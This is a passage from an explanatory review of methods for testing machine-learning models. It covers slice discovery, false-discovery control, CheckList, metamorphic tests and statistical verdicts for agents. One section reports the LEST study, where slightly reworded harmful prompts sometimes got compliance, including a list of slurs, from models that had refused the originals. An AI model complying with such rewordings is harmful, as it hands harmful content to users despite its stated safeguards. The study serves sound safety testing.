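Konforti and colleagues compared methods on four data sets with known failing groups, using two measures. For the discovered slice that best matches a known group, precision@10 is the share of the slice's ten most typical members that belong to the group, and matched group frequency is the share of all its members that do. The table gives both, in that order, for bottleneck models whose two parts were trained one after the other. GEORGE is an earlier method that clusters the tested network's own embeddings.

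| Data set | Known failing groups | Domino | GEORGE | HiBug2 | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Birds on the unusual background | 0.72 / 0.17 | 0.22 / 0.13 | 0.20 / 0.25 | 0.78 / 0.70 |
| CelebA | Blond men, women in heavy makeup | 0.63 / 0.45 | 0.49 / 0.17 | 0.55 / 0.51 | 0.92 / 0.66 |
| MetaShift | Outdoor cats, indoor dogs | 0.70 / 0.51 | 0.83 / 0.69 | 0.60 / 0.49 | 0.82 / 0.76 |
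| MNIST-Sum | Two unusual kinds of digit pair | 0.44 / 0.20 | 0.17 / 0.09 | 0.50 / 0.56 | 0.95 / 0.90 |

Domino's result on Waterbirds shows why the second measure is useful. The most typical pictures in its slices mostly belonged there, but the slices as a whole consisted largely of pictures that did not.

Part of CB-SLICE's lead probably comes from clustering only misclassified examples, among which the failing groups are overrepresented. Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, made the same change to a version of Domino for chest X-rays. Precision more than doubled for all but one type of embedding, though this was a single preliminary run. CB-SLICE also needs concept labels and works only on bottleneck models, so the owner of an ordinary network would have to train a second model, which might fail on different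 inputs.

*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) deals with object detection, where a detector may miss one bicycle in a picture and find the rest. A language model first writes hypotheses about conditions that could make the task hard, such as a bicycle partly hidden by a person, and adds others based on descriptions of regions in the images. A vision-language model then scores each object from 0 to 1 for how well it fits a hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, the error rate should rise with the score. GH-ESD sorts the objects that score above 0.5, fits a straight line in each of several overlapping windows, and keeps the hypothesis if the steepest slope exceeds 0.2.

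To test this, three researchers defined 21 failure patterns for object detectors, and annotators matched individual objects to them. GH-ESD reached a Precision@10 of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for HiBug2 and 0.28 for an adapted clustering method. It also returned only 102 slices, while HiBug2 returned 3,666. A language model classified 74% of GH-ESD's slices as relevant to a known pattern, compared with 36% of HiBug2's. The shorter list probably helps anyone who has to read it more than the gain in precision does.

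The benchmark is easier than a real audit in one respect, because Zhang and colleagues replaced the detectors' outputs with correct ones for every object outside the defined patterns, which removed the stray errors that can produce false slices. Taking the steepest of many slopes also favours chance patterns, since a window can contain as few as five objects. This bias may not matter much in practice, because a variant that uses rank correlation performed about as well, even with a correction for the number of hypotheses.

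Scores from different papers are hard to compare. On Waterbirds, Domino's Precision@10 was 1.00 in Zhang and colleagues' comparison but between 0.53 and 0.72 in Konforti and colleagues' comparison. The latter drew its validation images from the training set, where the failing groups are rare.

### Patterns that arise by chance

Each of these methods examines many groups and reports the worst, and some groups look bad by chance. Suppose an auditor tests 41 properties unrelated to a model's failures, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁴¹, or 88%.

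*Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018), a forerunner of SliceLine, limits false discoveries by setting an allowance for them. Each test uses up some of the allowance, and each discovery restores some. Sagadeeva and Boehm left such tests out of SliceLine, arguing that large minimum slice sizes and manual inspection make false discoveries unlikely. That is plausible for a table with millions of rows, but less so for the many audits of language models that use a few hundred questions or fewer.

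Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, propose a check called JANUS for audits of this kind. The auditor fixes a list of yes/no properties, such as "the question is long", and splits the examples into a discovery set and a holdout set. On the discovery set, JANUS computes the lift of each property g:

lift(g) = error rate with the property − error rate without it

To see how large a lift chance can produce, JANUS makes decoys. A decoy is a copy of a real property with its yes/no values shuffled among the examples, which keeps the number of yes values but breaks any link to the model's wrong answers. At a threshold τ, let R(τ) be the number of real properties whose lift is at least τ in either direction, and D(τ) the number of decoys. With L real properties and K decoys, the estimated false discovery proportion is

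FDP(τ) = (L / K) × D(τ) / max(1, R(τ))

The term (L / K) × D(τ) estimates how many real properties would pass by chance, and dividing it by the number that did pass gives the estimated share that passed by chance. JANUS uses the lowest threshold at which this share is 10% or less. With 10 properties and 200 decoys, for example, a threshold that six real properties pass is acceptable if no more than 12 decoys pass, because (10 / 200) × 12 / 6 = 0.10.

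For each property that passes, JANUS recomputes the lift on the holdout set. It confirms the property only if the lift has the same sign as before and is at least 10 percentage points.

Repantis and colleagues first tried JANUS on a task with a deliberately built-in difficulty. They gave 160 questions to the language model Claude Haiku 4.5, which had to find a renewal code in a set of tables for each one. For half of the questions, one table linked the project directly to its code. For the other half, the model had to go from project to vendor, from vendor to subsidiary and from subsidiary to code. It answered 102 questions correctly. The error rate was 65% on the long chains and 7.5% on the short ones, a lift of 57.5 points. In several cases the model answered with the vendor's or subsidiary's key, which it would have found partway along the chain.

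JANUS confirmed six of the ten properties. Five of them involved long chains, so they amount to one pattern. Unlike those five, the sixth was associated with fewer errors. The error rate was 22.5% when the needed rows came late in their tables and 50% when they didn't.

The researchers then used two public benchmarks for which nobody knows the true patterns. The model answered 84 of 150 questions correctly on MuSiQue, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs, and 56 of 115 on the shorter documents in LongBench v2. JANUS confirmed none of the seven properties tested on MuSiQue and none of the 41 on LongBench. SliceLine, run on the same answers, returned groups with error rates of 55% to 57% on MuSiQue and 85% to 93% on LongBench. Some of these groups may be real, but their high error rates are weak evidence because SliceLine chose the groups for having them.

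A separate analysis of the LongBench answers shows how much selection can exaggerate a property's lift. Of 34 properties, 20 had a lift of at least 10 points on the discovery set. Only one had a higher lift than 95% of the decoys, and its lift fell from 36 points on the discovery set to 5 on the holdout set.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is already a standard statistical method for this problem. For each property, the auditor calculates a p-value, here the share of all possible shuffles that give a lift at least as large as the real one. The procedure sorts the L p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest r for which the r-th p-value is at most q × r / L, and selects the properties with the r smallest p-values. With q = 0.10, it selected the same six properties as JANUS in the controlled audit and none on the benchmarks.

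The methods differed in how often they reported false patterns. Repantis and colleagues shuffled the model's right and wrong answers 50,000 times, so that any remaining pattern was false. Benjamini–Hochberg with the holdout check reported at least one pattern in 1.4% to 1.6% of runs, depending on the audit, and JANUS did so in 2.6% to 8.5%. JANUS did worst in the LongBench audit, which had 41 properties and only 100 decoys. A single property could pass only if no decoy matched its lift, which happens fairly often by chance with so few decoys. Using 1,000 decoys reduced false reports from 8.4% to 3.7%. For a fixed list of yes/no properties, Benjamini–Hochberg looks like the safer choice, and Repantis and colleagues don't claim that JANUS is better. The holdout check is worth using with either method, since it removed more than 60% of false reports in every audit.

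### What a few hundred examples can reveal

A strict check also misses real patterns. Its power is the probability that it detects a real pattern. Repantis and colleagues measured power for JANUS by simulating audits of the same sizes, in which one property raised the error rate by a chosen amount above 40% and the others had no effect. Each property was present in about half of the examples. The middle columns give the share of audits that confirmed the real pattern.

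| Discovery / holdout examples | Properties | 5-point gap | 10-point gap | 15-point gap | Gap confirmed about 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 / 80 (controlled) | 10 | 0.9% | 3.3% | 8.7% | 36–37 points |
| 75 / 75 (MuSiQue) | 7 | 1.0% | 3.7% | 9.7% | 36–37 points |
| 55 / 60 (LongBench) | 41 | 0.4% | 1.5% | 3.8% | 46–47 points |

The null results on the two benchmarks therefore do not rule out gaps of 15 points, which would matter in most applications. A positive result from the smallest audit would also be weak evidence. At that size, JANUS confirmed a real 15-point pattern less often (3.8%) than it reported a pattern when none existed (8.5%).

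Repantis and colleagues also give an approximation for how many holdout examples an audit needs:

n ≈ z² / (δ − c)² × [(p + δ)(1 − p − δ) / π + p(1 − p) / (1 − π)]

Here p is the error rate without the property, δ is the true gap, c is the minimum lift and π is the share of examples with the property. For an 80% chance of passing the holdout check, z is 0.84. If p is 40%, δ is 15 points and c is 10 points, the audit needs about 280 holdout examples when half of them have the property, and about 780 when a tenth do, in addition to the discovery set. If the true gap were exactly 10 points, it would pass only about half the time with any number of examples, because the observed gap is as likely to fall below the minimum as above it.

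An audit of a few hundred examples can therefore catch a failure as stark as the one on long chains, but it can't rule out moderate ones. Auditors can make better use of a limited number of examples by using the search only to choose one property that may be linked to failure, then collecting new examples to test that property alone. A single planned comparison needs no correction for multiple testing. With about 175 new examples that have the property and 175 that don't, a standard significance test at the 5% level would detect a difference between rates of 40% and 55% about 80% of the time.

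### From a slice to a cause

A confirmed slice shows that a model does worse on examples with a certain property, but that property may only be a proxy for another. In one of their chest X-ray experiments, Liu and colleagues deliberately mislabelled 30% of the positive frontal images in the training set. The word that best distinguished the failing slice was "portable", because portable X-rays are typically frontal. A hospital relying on that word might have looked for a fault in its portable machines instead of in the training labels.

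Different faults can also produce the same slice. If the tomato classifier fails on striped tomatoes, the training set may have too few of them, or it may have plenty with the wrong labels, and each problem needs a different fix. *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023) looks for the cause in the training data by estimating how each training example affected the model's performance on the slice. It lists the most harmful examples, which the plant could then check for wrong labels.

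CB-SLICE can sometimes trace a failure to one part of a bottleneck model. In the MNIST-Sum task, the model adds two handwritten digits. In one slice, the first part of the model misread a 3 on the right as a 2, so the sum came out as 5 instead of 6. Another slice contained pairs of ones without the red colouring that 90% of such pairs had in training. There the first part read both digits correctly, but the second part gave the wrong sum.

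A repair can work before anyone knows why the model fails. Zhang and colleagues retrained a detector with extra weight on images that matched "bicycle partially occluded by a person". Its average precision on bicycles rose from 27.2 to 33.6, compared with 28.6 after ordinary retraining on bicycle images. The result doesn't show why the detector had performed poorly on those bicycles.

The most direct way to establish a cause is to change the suspected property and keep everything else the same. Suppose a search at the packing plant finds that failures are concentrated in images from camera 7. The lens may be fogged, or the grower whose tomatoes pass that camera may supply most of the striped ones. The plant can tell which by running the same tomatoes past another camera.

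## Testing a model against stated expectations

Running the same tomatoes past two cameras also tests the classifier, without anyone having to know which tomatoes are ripe. If the classifier outputs "ripe" for a tomato on camera 7 and "unripe" for the same tomato on camera 8, at least one output is wrong. This test is useful because the plant has labels for only 10,000 photographs and will take millions more. Most inputs have no recorded correct output, which software testers call the oracle problem.

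Free text is harder to test. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* that a test expecting one exact output does not work for language models, because many differently worded answers can be right and the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. A tester can still state what to expect from very simple inputs, or how a change in the input should affect the output.

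### Three tests of one model

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) turned this idea into a method and a software tool, both called CheckList. The tester lists the capabilities that a language task needs, such as handling negation, names and typos, and writes up to three types of test for each. A minimum functionality test is a set of simple cases with known answers. An invariance test makes a change to the input that should not affect the output. A directional expectation test makes a change that should move the output in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one.

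The table shows one test of each type for a service that rates the sentiment of a text as positive, negative or neutral. The last three columns give the share of cases that commercial services failed in November 2019.

| Type | Test | Expectation | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | "The food is not poor." | Positive or neutral | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% |
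| Invariance | Replace "San Jose" with "Denver" in a tweet to an airline | Same sentiment | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Directional expectation | Add "You are lame." to the tweet | Sentiment no more positive than before | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% |

Only the minimum functionality test needs labels, and a template can supply them. The template "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}" is filled with every combination of words from the tester's lists, producing negative sentences such as "I didn't love the food". Three lists of ten entries give 1,000 labelled sentences. The other two tests work on unlabelled tweets. Ribeiro and colleagues treated changes of 0.1 or less in a service's scores as trivial and did not count them as failures.

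The services did worst when the negation came late in the sentence, failing on 90% to 100% of sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." These figures are historical, since the companies have had seven years to replace the models.

The study also showed that high accuracy on a slice can hide a failure. BERT, a research model that Ribeiro and colleagues tested alongside the services, was 91.5% accurate on the slice of ordinary test sentences containing a negation, but it failed 84.8% of the sentences with a late negation. Its accuracy on the slice was presumably high because ordinary sentences contain other clues to the sentiment.

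Ribeiro and colleagues spent about five hours with the team behind Microsoft's service to find out whether the method helps people who already test carefully. The team already had test sets for negation and other known problems. It thought of about 30 new tests, ran about 20 and found many previously unknown bugs, though the paper gives no count.

In a small experiment, eighteen people each had two hours to test a model that recognises duplicate questions. Those without guidance wrote 5.8 tests on average and found 2.2 bugs that they rated as worth investigating. Those with a list of capabilities wrote 10.2 tests and found 5.5 such bugs. Adding templates raised the number of cases per test from 5 to 198, but raised the number of bugs only to 6.2, a difference well within the variation between participants. Most of the benefit seems to have come from the list, which reminded people what to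 test.

### Metamorphic relations

Invariance and directional tests are both based on metamorphic relations, which software testers have used since 1998. A metamorphic relation links two or more inputs to a function f, and has the form

Rᵢ(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ))

If the inputs satisfy the relation Rᵢ, the outputs should satisfy Rₒ. For the two cameras, Rᵢ is "x₁ and x₂ show the same tomato" and Rₒ is "f(x₁) = f(x₂)". In practice, the tester transforms an existing input to get a second one, runs the model on both and checks whether the outputs satisfy Rₒ.

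The relation is exact for some conventional programs. A program that squares numbers must return the same result for x and −x, so any violation proves that the program is wrong. A program that returned the absolute value of x would also satisfy the relation, so passing the test does not prove that the program is correct.

Relations for language are rarely exact. The largest study so far, *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025), collected 191 relations from 44 papers. It implemented 36 of them and ran about 561,000 tests on three models that are now old: a 2023 version of GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2. In one test, GPT-4 had to decide whether one statement followed from another. It answered "neutral" for the original wording and "entailment" for a paraphrase, so at least one answer had to be wrong.

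On average, the models violated a relation in 18% of tests, but the figure ranged from 0% to 80% depending on the relation. Cho and colleagues then read 967 of the violations and judged 62% to be real failures and 38% to be false alarms. Many false alarms arose because the transformation had changed the input too much, as when a program that adds spelling mistakes turned "capital" into "apitpul". Others arose because the software comparing the answers failed to match two acceptable ones, such as "son" and "successor" for the relation between Charles II and Charles I. The researchers drew equal numbers of violations from every combination of model, task and relation, however common violations were in each, so the 38% is not an estimate for all violations.

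Because the inputs came from labelled collections, Cho and colleagues could also check how many wrong answers the relations missed. The model's first answer was wrong in about 37% of tests, but only 10% of all tests had both a wrong first answer and a violated relation. Metamorphic testing therefore missed nearly three quarters of the wrong first answers. A model that gives the same wrong answer twice satisfies an invariance relation. Another 11% of tests had a right first answer and a violated relation, and checking against the labels alone would have missed those violations.

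A study of science problems also shows that a more consistent model can be less correct. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 19 problems, changing the wording, the order of facts or the setting. It also repeated each problem unchanged to measure how much the answers varied by chance. It counted a response as stable if its similarity to a reference solution (1 is identical) changed by less than 0.05. The most stable model, Qwen3-30B, was stable in 79.6% of cases, but its average similarity was only 0.514. Hermes-4-70B was stable in 50.7% of cases and averaged 0.667. The paper concludes that larger models are more fragile, but its figures support this only in part. The larger Qwen3 model was less stable than the smaller one (69.7% against 79.6%), but the larger Hermes model was more stable than the smaller one (67.1% against 50.7%).

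### Turning published claims into tests

Developers of language models publish their own expectations in system cards, which describe a model's behaviour and risks. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) present LEST, a method for turning these cards' safety claims into tests. They applied it to the cards for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found 56 claims about self-harm, violence and bias.

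Only 29 of the 56 claims (51.8%) could be tested by sending prompts and reading the responses. Of the other 27 claims, 18 concerned internal behaviour or evaluations that an outsider can't observe or repeat, 6 concerned one component in isolation, and 3 couldn't be settled by any prompt. Of the 29 testable claims, 17 had at least one suitable prompt among 97 taken from a public safety benchmark. A refusal was the expected behaviour for 11 of the 29, and the benchmark had prompts for 9 of those.

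LEST tests these claims with an invariance relation: if a model refuses a harmful request, it should also refuse a slightly reworded version. A program made 1,836 variants by, for example, swapping in synonyms, paraphrasing or changing the group of people mentioned. Both models refused more than 95% of the original prompts. Three automated graders, deciding by majority, flagged 312 cases in which a model had refused the original but complied with a variant. Human reviewers read all 312 and confirmed only 19.

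Most false alarms came from faulty variants. In a general sample of 150 variants, 89% still asked for something harmful in the way the original did, but only 28% of the 312 flagged cases clearly did. Rewording sometimes makes a request harmless, and a model will usually answer a harmless request, so faulty variants are more common among the apparent failures. A tester who checks only a general sample of generated tests can greatly overestimate how many of the failing ones are valid.

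The 19 confirmed cases contradicted 6 of the 9 claims, but they made up only about 0.6% of the 3,417 responses to variants of refused prompts. The true number may be higher, because nobody checked the responses that the graders had marked as refusals. One lapse refutes a claim only if the claim means that the model always behaves as described. Some matches between claim and test are also debatable. The claim that Claude Opus 4.8 "does not produce unfair or stereotyped outputs" comes from a discussion of a question-answering benchmark in its system card, but the evidence against it was a list of slurs that the model supplied on request. The three researchers agreed only moderately on which claims a failure to refuse would contradict.

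### Small changes of wording

Automated graders caused some of LEST's false alarms. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025), Dong, Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by using instructions that a short program can check, such as "write at least 400 words". They had a language model write nine variants of each of the 541 prompts in IFEval, an existing benchmark. Three were rephrasings, three added a harmless extra instruction, and three changed a detail of the task, for example from "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words".

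Their measure, reliable@k, gives a model credit for a group of k prompts only if it passes all of them:

reliable@k = 1 if passed(y₁) + … + passed(yₖ) = k, and 0 otherwise

where yⱼ is the response to prompt j and passed(yⱼ) is 1 or 0. The reported score is the average over all groups. GPT-5 passed 95.9% of the original prompts but all ten prompts in only 78.4% of groups. Of the 46 models, the smallest Qwen3 model had the largest relative drop, 61.8%, from 58.0% to 22.2%.

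These drops could occur even if the variants were no harder than the original prompts. If GPT-5 had a 95.9% chance of passing each prompt, and the ten results in a group were independent, it would pass all ten only 0.959¹⁰ = 66% of the time. It did better than that because its failures were concentrated in certain groups. The changes in ranking are more informative. Gemma-3-27B ranked 17th among 26 open models on the original prompts, passing 84.3%, but seventh for passing all ten prompts in a group, which it did in 61.6% of groups. A developer comparing it with another model on the original benchmark would probably have picked the other, which passed 87.4% of the originals but was less dependable, passing all ten in only 56.7% of groups.

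### A verdict on an output that varies

Dong and colleagues had each model always choose the highest-scoring token, which removed most of the chance from their results. Deployed software often picks tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can succeed on one run and fail on the next. For this reason, *Acceptance-Test-Driven Evaluation Protocols for Business-Centric LLM Systems* (Liang, 2026) treats a test as a combination of a dataset, a grader, a threshold and a statistical decision rule.

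The simplest rule is to repeat the test and set a minimum pass rate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests 10 to 50 runs, with a threshold of 80% for a task that should succeed 90% of the time. Ten runs are too few for this, because an agent whose true success rate had fallen to 70% would still have a 38% chance of succeeding at least eight times. The guide also recommends requiring safety-critical tasks to succeed on every run, but an agent that fails 5% of the time has a 60% chance of passing all ten runs.

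Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, adds a third verdict, "inconclusive", for when there are too few runs to decide. With n runs and an observed pass rate p̂, the tester calculates the Wilson interval, a range of plausible values for the true pass rate:

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. The component passes if the whole interval is at or above the threshold, fails if the whole interval is below it, and otherwise needs more runs. Suppose the threshold is 85% and an agent succeeds in 90% of its runs:

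| Runs | Successes | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 78.6% to 95.7% | Inconclusive |
| 100 | 90 | 82.6% to 94.5% | Inconclusive |
| 200 | 180 | 85.1% to 93.4% | Pass |

It takes about 200 runs to show that the agent's true pass rate is above a threshold five percentage points below its observed rate. Bhardwaj puts the price of one complex run on a leading model at $5 to $15, so running each of 50 tests even 100 times would cost $25,000 to $75,000 every time the developers change the agent.

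A tester who checks the interval after every run and stops as soon as the agent passes would save money but pass too many bad agents, because each check gives a lucky streak another chance to count. Bhardwaj uses the sequential probability ratio test, which allows for repeated checking. Suppose the tester wants to distinguish a success rate of 90% from one of 80%, accepting a 5% chance of failing a 90% agent and a 10% chance of passing an 80% one. The tester keeps a running total, starting at 0. Each success adds ln(0.8/0.9) = −0.12, and each failure adds ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.69. The agent passes if the total falls to ln(0.10/0.95) = −2.25 and fails if it rises to ln(0.90/0.05) = 2.89. An agent would therefore pass if its first 20 runs all succeeded, or fail if its first five all failed. If the true rate is either 90% or 80%, the test takes about 54 runs on average, roughly half as many as a fixed-size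 test with the same risks.

A large test suite needs a correction for multiple testing, as a search through many slices does. Bhardwaj uses the Holm–Bonferroni method, which requires stronger evidence for each failure as the number of tests grows.

Repeating one prompt shows how much the output varies by chance, but not how the component handles other prompts. An agent that passes 200 runs of one request may fail every time a user rewords it, so a tester with a fixed number of runs has to divide them between repeats and variants.

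### Graders with an error rate of their own

All these calculations assume that the tester can tell a success from a failure. When a program can't check the output, testers often ask another language model to grade it, and that model makes mistakes too. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe such a grader by two numbers: its sensitivity q₁, the chance that it accepts a right response, and its specificity q₀, the chance that it rejects a wrong one. If the true success rate is θ, the expected share of responses that the grader accepts is

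p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

In their example, a grader rejects 10% of right responses and accepts 30% of wrong ones. A component that is always wrong scores 30%, and one that is always right scores 90%. The grader overstates the success rate of any component whose true rate is below 75% and understates it for any component above 75%. If the agent in the table has a true rate of 90%, it would score 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 84%. It would wrongly miss the 85% threshold, and more runs would make that wrong verdict more certain.

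A tester who knows q₀ and q₁ can solve the equation for θ:

θ̂ = (p̂ + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

For the agent, this gives (0.84 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.7 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.90, the true rate. People have to label a sample of responses that the grader has also judged to estimate q₀ and q₁. The labels add uncertainty, and dividing by q₀ + q₁ − 1, here 0.6, magnifies it. With 200 graded runs, and 100 right and 100 wrong responses in the labelled sample, the 95% interval for the agent is about 78% to 100%. With a perfect grader, 200 runs would have been enough for the agent to pass, but with this one the result is inconclusive. Lee and colleagues shorten the interval by collecting more labels for whichever kind of response contributes more of the uncertainty, which is the right responses when an agent usually succeeds.

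The correction also depends on the grader making mistakes at the same rates in the labelled sample and in the test. These rates may not match if a developer calibrates the grader on one model's responses and then uses it to grade another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) identifies this as the main risk of sharing a calibration between models. It also warns that its diagnostic checks can miss bias caused by a mismatch between labelled and test responses, and that the checks don't fully make up for a poor grader.

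### Failures that nobody imagined

One objection is that people write the expectations, so the tests can only catch the kinds of failure those people have thought of. Liang acknowledges that acceptance tests can encode incomplete requirements, and that developers may tune a system to a fixed suite. The paper recommends regularly replacing some of the tests and turning every failure that reaches users into a permanent test. It reports no results for either measure, and the second helps only after someone has encountered the failure.

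Generated tests partly answer the objection. A person states a general rule, such as "a paraphrase should get the same answer", and a program finds inputs that break it, so nobody at Google had to suspect a problem with Denver. Generated tests can also be fairly free of errors. Dong and colleagues had a language model check every generated prompt against the code that would grade the responses. In two trials with deliberately flawed prompts, it caught 898 of 900 and 2,997 of 3,000. Accidental flaws may be harder to spot than deliberate ones, though, and LEST's variants had also passed automated checks of grammar and meaning.

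However, generating more inputs does not add expectations. Adding paraphrases will not expose a model that gives the same wrong answer to all of them. Having more people write expectations helps. Microsoft's team thought of testing hashtags like "#IHateYou", which had not occurred to Ribeiro and colleagues. Coverage and mutation scores can give some idea of what a suite would still miss.

Labelled data remains the best protection against failures that nobody has imagined, because comparing outputs with labels reveals errors whether or not anyone expected them. The two approaches work well together. Cho and colleagues suggest using metamorphic tests to choose which inputs people should label, so that they focus on inputs for which the model's outputs have already been inconsistent. Developers can also turn a slice they discover in labelled data into a test. Few people would have thought of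 testing a pneumothorax detector on patients without chest drains, but once a radiologist had found the problem, anyone retraining the detector could check for it.

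## Measuring whether a test suite would catch a defect

Suppose the packing plant now has 10,000 labelled photographs, pairs of pictures of the same tomato from two cameras, and a separate test for striped tomatoes. These tests might still miss a fault in the next version of the classifier. Programmers have two established ways of judging a test suite, and researchers have adapted both to neural networks. Coverage measures how much of the program the tests exercise. Mutation testing deliberately introduces faults and counts how many the tests detect.

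### Counting active neurons

A common measure for ordinary software is line coverage, the share of lines of code that run during the tests. Tests can't reveal a fault in a line that never runs. Line coverage is of little use for a neural network, because practically the same code runs for every input. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) found that in most of the systems it tested, a single random input ran 100% of the code but activated less than 10% of the neurons.

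They therefore proposed neuron coverage. A neuron counts as covered if its activation exceeds a threshold t for at least one input in the test suite T:

NC(T, t) = (number of neurons with activation above t for at least one input in T) / (total number of neurons)

Take a tiny network that receives two numbers between 0 and 1, the redness r and the stripiness s of a tomato. It has four neurons, each of which replaces a negative sum with 0:

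h₁ = max(0, r − s)
h₂ = max(0, s − r)
h₃ = max(0, r + s − 1)
h₄ = max(0, 1 − r − s)

| Test input | r | s | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ripe tomato | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Plain unripe tomato | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Striped ripe tomato | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 |

With t = 0, the two plain tomatoes cover h₁ and h₄, so neuron coverage is 50%. Adding the striped tomato raises it to 100%. Here the low coverage was a useful sign that the suite lacked a kind of tomato. With t = 0.25, the same three inputs give 75%, because h₂ never exceeds 0.1. The calculation does not use the network's answers, so coverage would be the same even if the network labelled all three tomatoes wrongly.

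Pei and colleagues also used coverage to generate tests. DeepXplore starts with an input that several networks, all trained for the same task, put in the same class c. It picks one of the networks and changes the input in small steps to increase

(the other networks' scores for c) − λ₁ × (the chosen network's score for c) + λ₂ × (the activation of a neuron not yet covered)

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of each term. The search stops when the networks disagree, since at least one of them must then be wrong. In one case, a self-driving network steered left on a photograph of a road, which was correct, but steered right into the guard rail on a slightly darker version. DeepXplore found an input with a wrong output about once a second on a laptop. However, the first two terms look for disagreement directly, so this success doesn't show that the coverage term helped.

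### Finer ways to count

Later criteria also measure how strongly a neuron responds. For k-multisection coverage, the tester records the range of each neuron's activation on the training data, divides it into k equal sections and calculates the share of sections that the tests reach. If h₁ ranged from 0 to 1 in training and k is 4, the three tomatoes reach two of its four sections. Boundary coverage instead gives each neuron two targets, an activation above its training range and one below it. Strong activation coverage uses only the upper targets.

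Other criteria use the activations of several neurons together. Top-k coverage is the share of neurons that rank among the k most active in their layer for at least one test. Surprise coverage measures how far the activations for each test input lie from those for the training data, divides the possible distances into bands, and counts the bands that the tests reach. Neural Coverage, which Yuan and colleagues proposed in 2023, measures how widely the activations in each layer spread and how strongly they vary together, without using thresholds or bands.

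*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 89 papers in this field. It identifies the field's underlying assumption, that higher coverage makes finding wrong outputs more likely, and lists the link between coverage and the aims of testing as an open problem.

### Does higher coverage find more failures?

Most studies of this assumption use adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly until the network's answer is wrong. These come from research on attacks, but they also give testers many failures to measure against.

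In 2020, Harel-Canada and colleagues took a standard method for generating adversarial examples and added a term that rewarded higher neuron coverage. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) reports that the term made the method worse at producing adversarial examples. If coverage helps to find failures, the term should have improved the method, or at least done no harm. The term could also make the inputs look less natural.

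Yang and colleagues replicated a related study on a larger scale, with nine models and four data sets. They generated new inputs, separated those that raised coverage from those that did not, and retrained models on one group or the other. The models' resistance to adversarial examples did not differ significantly between the two groups. A coverage-guided generator also found fewer failures than one that follows the network's gradients, the directions in which small input changes most affect the output. But retraining on the failures from one generator did not fix those from the other, so the two generators found different kinds of failures.

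A more basic problem with Neural Coverage is that adding tests can lower it. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that this should never happen, because the old tests still exercise whatever they did before. For a single neuron, Neural Coverage is the variance of its activation. If two tests give activations of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests that give +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5.

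Yuan and colleagues suggested ignoring any test that lowers the value, but this makes the result depend on the order of the tests. For example, with the tests +10, −10, +5 and −5, the value is 100 if +10 and −10 come first, because the other two are ignored. If +5 and −5 come first, the value starts at 25 and ends at 62.5. Kim and colleagues measured the effect by shuffling two standard sets of test images 20 times for each of three networks. The lowest value was 0.84% to 4.22% below the highest on the simpler set and 7.46% to 10.42% below it on the other. If the value rises by 5% after a developer adds some tests, the order might therefore be the cause.

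Neural Coverage also has no maximum, so a tester can't use it to decide when to stop testing. Although it sums values from all layers, the last layer contributed more than 89% of the total in every case Kim and colleagues examined.

### Coverage in language models

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, tested seven coverage criteria on language models such as BERT, T5 and Llama-2, all of them small or old by current standards. They made altered copies of 5,000 inputs that a model had classified correctly. The model still classified some copies correctly, such as those with "Htow" for "How", but misclassified others with similar changes, such as "medicwne" for "medicine". If coverage is a sign of failures, adding the misclassified copies should raise it much more than adding the correctly classified ones.

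Copies with wrong answers added only 0.32% more coverage than harmless copies. In BERT and similar models, for example, strong activation coverage rose by 19.4 percentage points with harmless copies and 20.1 points with copies that had wrong answers. Many of these differences were statistically significant, so coverage does rise more with failures, but too little for a tester to use. Plain neuron coverage with a threshold of 0.25 could not rise at all in BERT, because the original inputs already covered 100% of the neurons.

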